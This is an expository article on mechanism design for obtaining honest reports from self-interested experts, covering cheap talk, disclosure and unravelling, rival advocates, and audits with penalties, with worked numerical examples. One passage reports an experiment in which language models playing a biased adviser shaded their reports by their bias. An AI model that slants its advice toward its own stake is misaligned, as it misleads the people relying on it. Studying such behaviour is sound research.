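# Getting honest reports from self-interested experts: verification, bets, warranties and penalties

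## Why an interested expert's word is not enough

Decision-makers often depend on someone who knows more than they do and gains from one particular answer. For example, a surgeon paid per operation advises on whether to operate, and a broker on commission recommends a fund. Getting a believable report from such a person is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies which rules and payments lead to good decisions when people hold private information and pursue their own interests. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz started the field in 1960 by treating institutions as communication systems in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome.

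The principal must make a decision, and the expert has information that bears on it. That information is private if the principal cannot observe it directly. The expert's stake is whatever the expert gains or loses from the decision or from the event being reported on, apart from any payment for the report. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of talent scouts. A football club has plenty of statistics on a player, but it also pays a scout to judge balance and positioning, and nobody can check that judgement against a record. Baseball scouts get a bonus if a prospect they recommended makes the team, so they have some reason to recommend prospects.

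### A consultant and a plant

Suppose a company must decide whether to build a new plant, which would gain it 100 if demand is high and lose it 100 if demand is low. It hires a consultant, who studies the market and learns whether the case for building is strong, with a 0.8 probability of high demand, or weak, with a 0.3 probability. The company knows only that the case has a one-third chance of being strong and a two-thirds chance of being weak. If the company builds, the consultant also earns 20, regardless of demand, from an outside party such as a construction firm, so the money doesn't come out of the company's earnings. The company knows about this payment, and both sides care only about their average earnings.

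If the probability of high demand is p, building is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, to the company.

| | Strong case | Weak case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the case | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| Probability of high demand | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Value of building to the company | 60 | −40 | −6.7 |
| Consultant's gain if the company builds | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Building loses 6.7 on average, so without advice the company does not build and earns nothing. If it could rely on the consultant, it would build only in the strong case and earn 60 one time in three, an average of 20. An honest report is therefore worth at most 20 to the company.

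Suppose the consultant simply makes a recommendation. The consultant says "build" in both the strong and the weak case, because the 20 is the same in both. The company therefore learns nothing from the recommendation and stays with its original estimate. One time in three, it passes up a project worth 60. The consultant loses too, because an honest expert whom the company believed would earn 20 one time in three.

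Subtler wording does not help. The company gains 60 from building in the strong case and loses 40 in the weak one, so it will build only if it thinks the strong case has a chance of at least 0.4. Before any message it puts that chance at one third, and its estimates after the possible messages must average one third. At least one message therefore leaves its estimate below 0.4, and the company refuses to build. A consultant who wants the plant in both cases would never send that message if another had any prospect of getting the plant built, so no message can get it built.

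A recommendation can be believable without being honest. Suppose the consultant could commit in advance to always saying "build" in the strong case and saying it three times in four in the weak case. A recommendation to build would then raise the company's estimated probability of the strong case to exactly 0.4, just enough for it to go ahead. The company would build five times in six and, on average, gain nothing. Theorists call this setting Bayesian persuasion. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of graduate slides from MIT, distinguishes it from ordinary advice because ordinary advisers cannot commit to a disclosure rule.

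### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk consists of statements that the speaker can make at no expense and that nobody can check. The consultant is an extreme case, someone who wants the same thing whatever the facts are. Many advisers have interests closer to those of the people they advise. For example, an economist who always wants interest rates slightly lower than the central bank does may still agree that a weak economy calls for a cut. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such an adviser can convey.

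Most later work uses one version of their model, the uniform-quadratic case. The truth is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert sees ω and sends a message, and the principal then chooses an action a. The principal loses (a − ω)², so the principal wants the action to equal the truth. The expert loses (a − ω − b)², so the expert wants the action to exceed the truth by b. Both of them know this bias b.

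Fully honest reporting fails when the expert wants an action that exceeds the true value, ω, by b. If the principal took each report at face value, the expert would report ω + b and get exactly the action they wanted. If the principal subtracted b from every report, the expert would add 2b instead, and each larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration.

The expert can still be truthful with a vaguer message, such as saying only whether ω lies below or above some cutoff t. The principal's best action is then the middle of the reported interval, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". The expert will report truthfully on both sides of the cutoff only if an expert who sees exactly t is indifferent between the two actions, so the expert's ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between them. Solving gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

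With a bias of 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the principal chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert who sees 0.2 would like the principal to choose 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the expert says "low". As a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains, this is why the intervals have to be unequal. The upper one must be long enough that an expert in the lower one would push the action too high by claiming it. As the bias grows the cutoff falls, and at a bias of 1/4 it reaches zero. The lower interval then disappears, and the expert can't convey any information.

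Smaller biases allow more intervals. Applying the same indifference condition at each cutoff makes every interval 4b longer than the one below it. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) compute the maximum for several biases in *Truthful AI Advisors*: seven intervals at 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At a bias of 0.04, the four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, so for almost half of all possible truths the expert can say nothing more exact than "above 0.51".

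No code does better than intervals, and Wolitzky gives the proof. Of any two actions the principal might end up choosing, the expert prefers the lower one when the truth is low and the higher one when it is high, and is indifferent at a single point. The truths that lead to each action therefore form unbroken intervals. At the point of indifference, the expert's and the principal's ideal actions both lie between the two actions. Those ideals are b apart, so the two actions must be at least b apart, and only a limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1.

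The vagueness leaves both parties worse off. At a bias of 0.1, the principal's average squared error is 0.083 with no communication and 0.031 with two intervals; honest reports would bring it to zero. The expert's average loss is always the principal's plus b², so before learning the truth the expert would also prefer the more informative exchange, but has an incentive to overstate the number after seeing it.

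The theory gives an upper limit on what talk can convey, not a forecast, because there is always also an equilibrium in which the principal ignores everything the expert says. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, and later theorists have given that some formal support. The limit also depends on how many things the expert knows about. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not mind which good it is, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better. In Wolitzky's example, that statement raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But this result depends on the seller's indifference, and Wolitzky doubts that such results would hold if the seller had small private preferences, such as a slightly better margin on one of the goods.

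People in laboratory experiments tend to be more honest than theory predicts. In the studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, subjects conveyed less information as interests diverged, as predicted, but often more than the most informative equilibrium permits. In their own experiment, eight language models played the expert and showed the same excess more strongly. The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. It would be unwise to rely on such honesty, because it comes from scruple or a failure to think strategically, and a principal cannot easily tell how much of either is present in an expert with a large stake.

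### What an arrangement has to satisfy

Anything that is to improve on bare talk has to meet some conditions, and the same few recur throughout the subject.

An arrangement is incentive compatible if the expert does at least as well by telling the truth as by any lie. For the consultant this is a pair of inequalities, one for each case. If the company acts on whatever it hears, then in the strong case the truth earns 20 and a lie earns nothing, which is fine. In the weak case the truth earns nothing and a lie earns 20. Bare advice therefore fails by exactly 20, and a flat fee leaves the gap where it was, because the consultant collects the fee either way. (A flat fee also invites moral hazard, a change in someone's hidden behaviour because another party bears the cost. Here the consultant might skip the market study.)

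The participation constraint requires that the expert expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. Whether a contract meets it depends on when the expert can leave. Suppose a contract leaves the consultant 30 better off in the strong case and 10 worse off in the weak one, for an average gain of 3.3. A consultant who must sign before studying the market would accept. One who can study the market first and then leave would stay only in the strong case. Whitmeyer and Zhang let the expert leave at either point, which they consider realistic for advisers, and the later exit is harder to guard against.

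Limited liability caps what the expert can be made to lose. In formal models, it usually means payments to the expert cannot be negative. It rules out many arrangements that would work in theory, because the obvious penalty for lying is a large fine, which many experts could not pay.

Separation occurs when experts with different information choose different actions, so that their actions reveal what they know. There is no separation when a consultant says "build" regardless of what they know.

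The number of possible contracts is enormous, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. By this principle, any result that a contract produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a simpler one, in which the expert reports the private information directly and does best by reporting it truthfully. To see why, suppose that under some contract the consultant sends message X in the strong case and message Y in the weak case. Write a new contract under which the consultant names the case, and the company then does whatever the old contract prescribed after X or Y. If the consultant could gain by naming the wrong case under the new contract, they could also have gained by sending the wrong message under the old one, and would already have been doing so.

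The proof assumes that the principal is bound to act as the contract prescribes, even when the report makes another action more attractive. Principals often cannot bind themselves like this. A chief executive may promise an investment bank a fee schedule but is unlikely to promise to follow its advice. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, construct an example with only two possible truths in which a contract with three messages produces a result that no contract with two messages can match. The third message is deliberately ambiguous, and it works because it withholds information that the principal would otherwise use. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that part of the revelation principle still holds for a single expert. The principal can still ask for the information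 directly, and telling the truth remains one of the expert's best responses, but the expert may not always do so.

### Paying for the report alone

If the company can commit, the principle shows what it could achieve by paying for the report alone. The consultant's stake is 20 in both cases, so the two reports must be worth the same to the consultant, who would otherwise always make the more valuable one. The cheapest way to make them equal while building only in the strong case is to pay 20 for the report "weak". The company then earns 60 one time in three and pays 20 two times in three, so it keeps 6.7 on average of the 20 that honest advice is worth.

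So the company can pay for honesty here, but only on poor terms. The consultant is indifferent between lying and telling the truth in both cases. If the payment is a little below 20, the consultant always reports "strong", and if it is a little above, the consultant always reports "weak", so the company has to know the consultant's stake exactly. Someone who has studied nothing can also collect the 20 by reporting "weak".

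Krishna and Morgan similarly find that, in the uniform-quadratic model, full honesty is always feasible, even under limited liability, but never optimal for the principal. To get it, the principal pays 2b(1 − ω) for a report of ω, where b is the expert's bias, so that low reports, which go against that bias, earn the most. The average payment is b. At a bias of 0.1, the principal therefore pays 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0.083 expected loss from deciding with no information. Under the best contract, the principal pays for exact reports over at most the lowest quarter of the range and relies on unpaid, vague reports for the rest.

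### Evidence and later events

The company does not yet have a way to treat a true report differently from a false one. Evidence about the claim can provide one. The consultant may have verifiable evidence, which an expert can withhold but cannot fake, such as signed orders from customers. Or the company may pay for an audit, which checks whether the report was true. In both cases, what the consultant can safely say depends on what the consultant knows.

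The value of a payment tied to a later outcome depends on how likely the expert thinks that outcome is. A promise of 10 if demand turns out high is worth 8 to a consultant in the strong case and 3 to one in the weak case. A consultant with good reason to expect high demand also expects to lose less from a penalty for low demand. Proper scoring rules, which reward forecasts for accuracy, and warranties, which make the expert pay if a stated outcome fails to occur, both use this difference.

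Whitmeyer and Zhang show that when pay can depend on both the report and what turns out to be true, a principal can induce an expert to gather essentially any information the principal wants and report it honestly. If the expert is indifferent to risk and can face large enough penalties, this costs no more than it would if the principal could watch the expert work. A cap on penalties can raise the cost, and so does an expert's dislike of risk.

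They assume, however, that both sides eventually learn the truth and can make a contract depend on it. Krishna and Morgan assume that a contract cannot depend on the truth, because a court or other third party may find it hard to establish even afterwards.

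## Voluntary disclosure of evidence, and rival experts

Suppose the consultant has signed orders from customers only when demand is strong, and nobody can forge them. The consultant wants the plant built, so he shows the company the orders whenever they exist. If he shows none, the company concludes that demand is weak and does not build. The company thus earns the full 20 that honest advice is worth and pays nothing for the report, whereas buying an honest report cost it 13.3 on average.

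### Grossman's box of apples

The argument for two cases takes only one step of reasoning. Economists call the general version the unravelling argument, and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "there are at least three apples in the box", but may not lie. Grossman justifies the ban on lying by noting that anyone can count the apples afterwards for free. An honest seller would therefore guarantee the statement, and buyers would ignore a statement without a guarantee.

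Now suppose the seller says "at least six". That is true of any box with six or more apples, and a trusting buyer might pay for 53, the average of the numbers from 6 to 100. But a seller with seven apples could have said "at least seven", and one with eighty could have said "at least eighty", which would have raised the buyer's estimate and the price. Of the sellers who could truthfully say "at least six", only one with exactly six apples couldn't name a higher number, so buyers read "at least six" as exactly six, and silence as an empty box. The seller's best statement is then the highest true minimum, which reveals the number of apples.

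This may look circular, since a seller with seven apples gains from stating the larger number only if buyers respond to it. Grossman's general proof relies instead on the seller's freedom to state the exact number. Suppose sellers with six apples and sellers with ten were equally common and made the same statement. Buyers would pay for eight, so a seller with ten would do better to say "exactly ten" and collect the price of ten. The same reasoning applies whenever sellers with different numbers make the same statement, so in equilibrium every statement reveals the seller's number.

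This is unsurprising when many sellers compete, because a seller with good apples wants to stand out. Grossman argues that it also happens with a monopolist, because buyers still compare what the monopolist said with what they would have said about a fuller box. Grossman chose a seller with no repeat customers and no reputation to protect, who has the most to gain from misleading people. Buyers need no experience of the seller either, and only have to work out who would benefit from staying silent. Under these conditions, a law that forced sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

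Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the steps with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the average among the silent is 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would gain by revealing too. Once they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, and more students want to reveal. Each round halves the gap between the silent students' average and 2.0, until nobody above 2.0 gains from silence.

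### The four premises

The argument holds only if proof costs nothing, the audience knows the expert has the evidence, the audience draws the sceptical conclusion from silence, and everyone agrees on which evidence is favourable. To compare what happens when each premise fails, suppose a seller's product is worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth.

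If proving the value costs the seller 10, the worst fifth of sellers stay silent. Buyers then value a silent seller's product at 10, the average of 0 and 20. A seller whose product is worth exactly 20 is indifferent, because paying for proof and staying silent both leave that seller with 10. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody proves anything. Smith adds that proof does not raise the average price, which is 50 with or without it. When proof costs 10, four in five sellers pay for it, an average of 8 across all sellers, so sellers would do better if they could commit in advance never to disclose.

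The cost may lie in explaining as well as in checking. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining that contribution to a patient might take four years' worth of medical training. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" takes a second to say, but no third party could verify it. (For such cases Grossman has a second model, in which the seller offers a warranty instead of a proof.)

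In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping competitors. One of Dye's answers is that a manager may have no news and be unable to prove it. Investors then can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Since a manager with no news is average in expectation, the share price of silent firms is higher than it would be if silence always meant bad news.

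Smith's slides give the equation for the point at which an expert is indifferent between proof and silence. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, it has these solutions:

| Chance that the seller has no evidence | Sellers with evidence stay silent below | Share of silent sellers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 1% | 9.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% |
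| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |

Even a small doubt about whether a seller has evidence has a large effect. If only one seller in a hundred has none, sellers in the bottom 9% of the range can hide by staying silent. But the threshold never reaches the average of 50, so an expert with better than average news always discloses it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes Grossman's result as the limiting case of Dye's model where the sender is certain to have evidence.

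The same doubt costs the company money even when nobody misleads it. Suppose strong demand produces signed orders only three times in four. When the consultant shows none, there is still a one in nine chance that demand is strong, which is far too low to justify building. So the company misses a quarter of the good projects, and the advice is worth 15 to it instead of 20.

An expert may also have several pieces of evidence, and the audience may not know how many. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews models of this kind, including one by Shin in which the expert has a set of good and bad results and can show any of them. If a company publishes two successful trials, a reader cannot tell whether it ran two or six. In all of these models, the unravelling stops because the expert cannot prove that nothing is left to show. Registering every trial in advance would let readers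 know how many there were, and the unravelling argument would hold again.

Buyers' scepticism matters just as much. If all buyers took silence to mean an average product, every seller below 50 would stay silent, and buyers would pay 50 for products worth 25 on average. Even a minority of trusting buyers lets some sellers hide poor products. Suppose a quarter of buyers value a silent seller's product at 50, the rest correctly infer the average value of silent sellers' products, and the price is the average of all buyers' valuations. The worst fifth of sellers then stay silent, as they would if all buyers were sceptical but proof cost 10.

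Finally, the audience has to know what the expert would like it to believe. Smith describes companies whose disclosures reach both investors and potential competitors. News that customers want more of a product raises the share price but may also attract a new competitor. In a model by Darrough and Stoughton, a company discloses everything if the competitor will probably enter anyway, but may keep quiet if the competitor's decision depends on the disclosure. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which companies disclose only moderate values. Silence may then mean very good or very bad news, so investors would be wrong to treat it as the worst possible news.

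### Tests of scepticism towards silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver who had to act on it. They also asked both players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

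Participants' beliefs show that the problem lay with the receivers. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their own stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they believed about silent senders.

Suppose a sender knows a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and wants a receiver to guess high, while the receiver wants to guess accurately. In theory, the receiver guesses 1 after silence, and every sender with a higher number discloses it. But if receivers guess 2.2 after silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by keeping quiet, while a sender with a 3 still discloses. The undisclosed numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess 0.7 too high. These senders are making no mistake, and will keep withholding as long as receivers guess too high.

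That makes feedback important. Someone who buys the same thing every week may learn what a seller's silence means, but someone choosing a surgeon or buying a house gets little practice. For decisions like these, the experiment weakens Grossman's case against compulsory disclosure, even if proof is free.

Managers in stock markets also depart from the theory in the other direction, often announcing bad news they could have kept to themselves. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. In these models, managers care only about the current share price, but real managers may fear a lawsuit for late disclosure or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Yet companies also redact contracts they must file with the regulator, and managers decline some questions on calls with investors. Smith thinks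 the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation for this withholding, because the managers clearly have the information.

### Rivals who hold evidence

A principal who is not sceptical enough may still learn the truth if a second party wants the opposite outcome. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when such competition helps.

Suppose a trusting buyer takes silence to mean that a product is worth 50. The seller and a competitor both hold proof of its true value, and the competitor gains when the buyer values it less. If the product is worth 20, the seller keeps quiet, but the competitor has a reason to produce the proof. If it is worth 80, the seller produces the proof. Someone gains by correcting the buyer's estimate whenever it is wrong, so the buyer learns the true value without having to be sceptical.

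This is the usual defence of adversarial trials. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Paul Milgrom*, it holds if the parties are equally well informed, both have access to evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them prefers the decision that even a naive judge would reach with full information.

That last condition rules out parties with shared interests. If the second party is another dealer in the same product, both want a high estimate and neither will disclose evidence that would lower it. Similarly, ten estate agents who all earn commission on a sale are no safer than one. The number of experts therefore matters less than whether one of them loses when the principal errs in a given direction.

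The more often the competitor lacks proof, the more a trusting buyer overpays on average. If the competitor has proof only half the time, the buyer pays 20 half the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 35 for a product worth 20. A buyer who knows how often the competitor has proof can allow for this, but doing so again requires the scepticism that the competitor was supposed to replace.

The seller and the competitor can also collude. The seller in this example gains 30 from the competitor's silence. If the competitor would gain only 10 by speaking up, the seller can pay the competitor between 10 and 30 to stay silent, which leaves both better off at the buyer's expense. Opposition is most reliable when the parties' interests conflict completely, as when two people dispute the ownership of a fixed sum, because one then gains everything the other loses and no payment for silence can benefit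 both.

### Paid advocates

Often nobody has the evidence yet, and the principal must give someone a reason to look for it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study experts whose pay depends on the decision rather than on the evidence they supply, like a lawyer who earns a fee only by winning. They argue that hiring two partisans can be better than hiring one neutral investigator.

Suppose a government can raise a tariff, cut it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence for either change takes an investigator 1 unit of effort and succeeds four times in ten, independently of the search for evidence for the other. If the government sees evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it leaves the tariff alone.

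Suppose one investigator covers both sides and earns a reward whenever the tariff changes. Searching one side produces a change 40% of the time, and searching both produces one only 48% of the time, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search adds 8 percentage points and costs 1, so the reward must be at least 12.5 to justify it. At that reward, the government pays 6 on average for work that costs 2. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second search would make a change less likely, and no reward of this kind would induce it.

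Now suppose the government hires two advocates and pays each only if the tariff moves in the direction that advocate argues for. Each wins 24% of the time, so a reward of about 4.2 covers the cost of searching, and the government pays an average of 2 in total. Advocates also reduce the harm from concealment. A lone investigator who found evidence for both sides would gain by hiding the evidence for one of them. An advocate will also hide unfavourable evidence, but the other advocate is looking for the same evidence and wants to show it.

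The saving in this example comes from tying pay to the decision. A government that could pay directly for each piece of evidence could offer a single investigator 2.5 per item and again pay 2 on average. *Partisan Advocates* considers contracts that depend on both the decision and the information supplied, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when each partisan argues one side. Someone who already wants the tariff raised needs less pay to look for reasons to raise it.

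Unequal resources can also distort advocacy. If the advocate for a higher tariff finds evidence 40% of the time and the opposing advocate only 10%, the government sees only evidence for an increase 36% of the time and only evidence for a cut 6% of the time. This can happen even when every document is genuine and the case for a cut is just as strong. To decide well, the government has to know how thoroughly each side was able to search.

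### Rivals who can only talk

Without evidence, the principal can only compare what the experts say. Suppose that in the uniform-quadratic model, where the truth lies between 0 and 1, two experts know the truth and report separately. Both want the action to be too high, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. The principal can follow the lower report. If one expert tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating and loses by understating. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) proves that full honesty is always possible in equilibrium when biases point the same way.

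This is unreliable, because two experts who can talk beforehand can both add 0.1 and both gain. They need no agreement if the second expert hears the first. The first exaggerates a little, and the second, who also wants a higher action, repeats the exaggeration. An earlier paper by Krishna and Morgan, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that there is no equilibrium in which experts who speak in turn reveal everything. Consulting both is worthwhile if and only if their biases are opposed, in which case a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

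When opposed experts report separately and disagree, splitting the difference rewards whichever one lied. Suppose one expert wants the action 0.1 too high and reports 0.6, while the other wants it 0.1 too low and reports 0.5. If the principal chooses 0.55, the first expert has moved the action up if the truth is 0.5, and the second has moved it down if the truth is 0.6. To remove both incentives to lie, the principal has to choose an action outside the range of the two reports, either at most 0.4 or at least 0.7.

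Suppose the principal will respond to conflicting reports with an action that deters both experts. If their biases are equal and opposite, Ambrus and Takahashi's condition then permits full honesty up to a bias of 1/4. A single expert with that bias can convey nothing. At larger biases, full honesty is impossible because, for some pairs of reports, no action between 0 and 1 would deter both experts. Even below that limit, the threat is hard to believe, since a principal who hears 0.5 and 0.6 has no obvious reason to think that the truth is 0.7.

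*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a decision has several parts, two rival experts can almost always reveal everything, however much their interests conflict with the principal's. In this equilibrium, the principal believes each expert on only one dimension of the question, chosen so that the expert has no reason to lie about it.

Ambrus and Takahashi explain this with a budget that a policymaker must divide between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending and the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending, and healthcare gets the rest. The right-wing analyst's report can therefore move money only between education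 and healthcare, so that analyst gains nothing by lying. Likewise, the left-wing analyst's report can move money only between the military and healthcare.

The difficulty is that spending cannot be negative. If the budget is 100, the right-wing analyst might report 60 for education and the left-wing analyst 50 for the military. These add up to more than the budget, so the policymaker knows that at least one report is false, but not which one. To keep both analysts honest, the policymaker must then choose a budget that neither analyst would prefer to the result of telling the truth. Such a budget exists if the biases are small compared with the range of possible decisions. If they are large and point in sufficiently different directions, it may not exist, in which case full honesty fails. Levy and Razin found that full honesty also failed when they added noise to Battaglini's model.

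Ambrus and Takahashi then rule out drastic reactions by requiring that nearly identical reports lead to nearly identical actions. When a decision has two parts and the range of possibilities has a smooth boundary, this makes full honesty impossible if the experts' biases point in different directions, even if the biases are small. But under mild conditions, two experts can still convey a minimum amount of information however large their biases are, unless the biases are exactly opposed.

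## Audits and penalties for false reports

Suppose the consultant, who earns 20 if the company builds the plant, has no signed orders to show. The company can still pay an outside analyst to review the market study and determine whether the case was strong or weak. This audit checks what the consultant knew when reporting, not how demand later turned out. A penalty for low demand would punish an honest consultant in one strong case out of five.

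The company needs to audit only reports of a strong case, because the consultant gains nothing by falsely reporting a weak one. Suppose it audits a share q of these reports before it starts to build. If it finds a lie, it drops the plant and the consultant pays a penalty F. In the weak case, the truth earns the consultant nothing. A lie earns 20 with probability 1 − q and costs F with probability q, so it does not pay as long as 20(1 − q) is at most qF. The lowest audit probability that deters lying is therefore

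q = 20/(20 + F).

The table shows the results if each audit costs 12 and one report in three is of a strong case.

| Penalty F | Share of "strong" reports audited | Average spending on audits | What the company keeps of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 50% | 2 | 18 |
| 180 | 10% | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 1,980 | 1% | 0.04 | 19.96 |

Even in the first row, the company keeps much more than the 6.7 it keeps when it pays for honest reports without checking them. But if it can audit only after the plant is under way, a liar keeps the 20, and the share of reports the company must audit rises to 20/F. A penalty of 20 then deters lying only if the company audits every report.

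### Why a huge penalty is not enough

Rare audits with ruinous fines work in theory and look best in the table, but they have several practical problems. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) uses this scheme as a benchmark called "Huge-Penalty", which audits each report with some tiny probability and sets a larger fine as that probability shrinks.

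The most obvious limit on penalties is the expert's wealth. If the consultant owns only 20, a court can order a payment of 180 but collect only 20, so the company has to audit half of the strong reports. A consultant who owns nothing risks only the 20 from the plant, and the company must audit every strong report. The required audit rate depends on the expert's wealth relative to the gain from a false report. An expert with savings of 100,000 who would gain 2 million from a false report needs auditing 95% of the time.

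The company can give a poor expert something to lose by holding back a fee it would pay anyway. Withholding a fee of 30 until after any audit lowers the share of reports it must audit from 100% to 40%. But raising the fee for this purpose isn't worthwhile here, because each extra 1 in fees saves at most 0.2 in audits.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose the analyst misreads one honest study in twenty and declares the report false. With a penalty of 20, one honest "strong" report in forty costs the consultant 40, counting the lost commission. With a penalty of 180 and fewer audits, one in two hundred costs 200. The average loss is 1 either way, but a consultant who dislikes risk will want more pay under the second scheme or will turn down the job. An honest consultant who copies a figure wrongly faces the same risk if the analyst cannot tell a slip from a lie. Audits can also miss lies.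 If the analyst catches only half of them, the company has to audit twice as often, and with a penalty below 20 even auditing every report is not enough.

Judges may also decline to enforce a very large penalty. Suppose they always uphold a penalty of 20 but uphold one of 180 only one time in ten, because ruining the consultant seems out of proportion to a false report. The consultant expects a proven lie to cost 18 in penalties, less than the 20 under the smaller penalty. If the company has also cut its audits to one report in ten, a lie earns the consultant 16.2 on average.

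Finally, the company may not carry out the audits. If the threat of an audit deters every lie, no audit ever finds one, and a company that pays 12 for each audit will be tempted to stop. If the company cannot commit to auditing, then in equilibrium the consultant lies just often enough to make an audit worth its cost. Catching a lie saves the company 40, so an audit that costs 12 breaks even when three in ten "strong" reports are false. This happens when the consultant lies in about 21% of weak cases, and the company then earns 14.3 on average. If fines go to the state, a larger penalty lets the company audit less often but doesn't change how often the consultant lies or how much the company earns.

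### Lenders, hospitals and prizes

Economists call this subject costly state verification. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) traces it to Townsend's (1979) model of lending. In the model, the borrower sees how much a project has earned but the lender does not, so the borrower would like to report a low return and repay little.

Suppose the borrower's report alone determines whether the lender inspects the books. The payment must then be the same for every report that doesn't lead to an inspection, or the borrower would always report the return with the smallest payment. The contract therefore resembles an ordinary loan, with a fixed repayment and an inspection only when the borrower says the project earned less than that. For example, if returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the fixed repayment is 50, the lender inspects half the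 time and collects 37.5 on average. In a default the lender takes everything the project earned, because taking less would require a higher fixed repayment to collect the same total, and so more frequent inspections. Border and Sobel (1987) later modeled a principal who chooses payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth.

These models allow payments between the two sides. Ben-Porath and colleagues instead study rivals competing for the same thing, with no payments allowed. For example, a government must decide which town gets a hospital. Every town wants it, and each knows better than the government how much it would use one. The government can check a town's claim at a cost, and a check always reveals the truth, but the only punishment for a lie is not getting the hospital.

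Under the best rule, the government chooses a favoured town and a threshold. If every other town's reported value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favoured town gets the hospital and the government checks nobody. Otherwise the government checks the town whose reported value minus checking cost is highest, and builds there if the report is true. At the threshold, the government is indifferent between giving the hospital to the favoured town unchecked and paying for a check. If t is the favoured town's value and c the cost of checking it, the threshold is t\* − c, where t\* solves E(t) = E(max{t, t\*}) − c and E stands for the average.

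Suppose there are two towns, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. Then t\* is 40. If the other town reports less than 40, the favoured town gets the hospital unchecked. The government earns 60.8 on average and checks 60% of the time. It would earn 58.7 if it always checked the higher report, and 50 if it chose a town at random.

Neither town can gain by lying. If the other town is below 40, an exaggerated report either changes nothing or leads to a check, which the town fails. The favoured town's report matters only if the other town reports more than 40, and then the favoured town cannot win without a check.

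The government tends to favour towns that are expensive to check, have good prospects or have a fairly certain value. A favoured town may still rarely win. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favoured party gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival costs almost nothing to check and nearly always clears the threshold.

Under this rule, telling the truth is best whatever the other towns report. *Optimal Allocations with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2024) shows that this can stop being true when the principal can make only a limited number of checks. Under the paper's best rule, telling the truth is best on average over the reports others might make, but someone who already knew those reports might do better by lying.

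Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) find that a simple appeals system is optimal when the principal faces a single applicant and has some information of its own. The principal grants the applicant's request if that information is favourable enough. Otherwise, it refuses unless the applicant appeals, and it checks every appeal. The principal loses nothing by making its information public.

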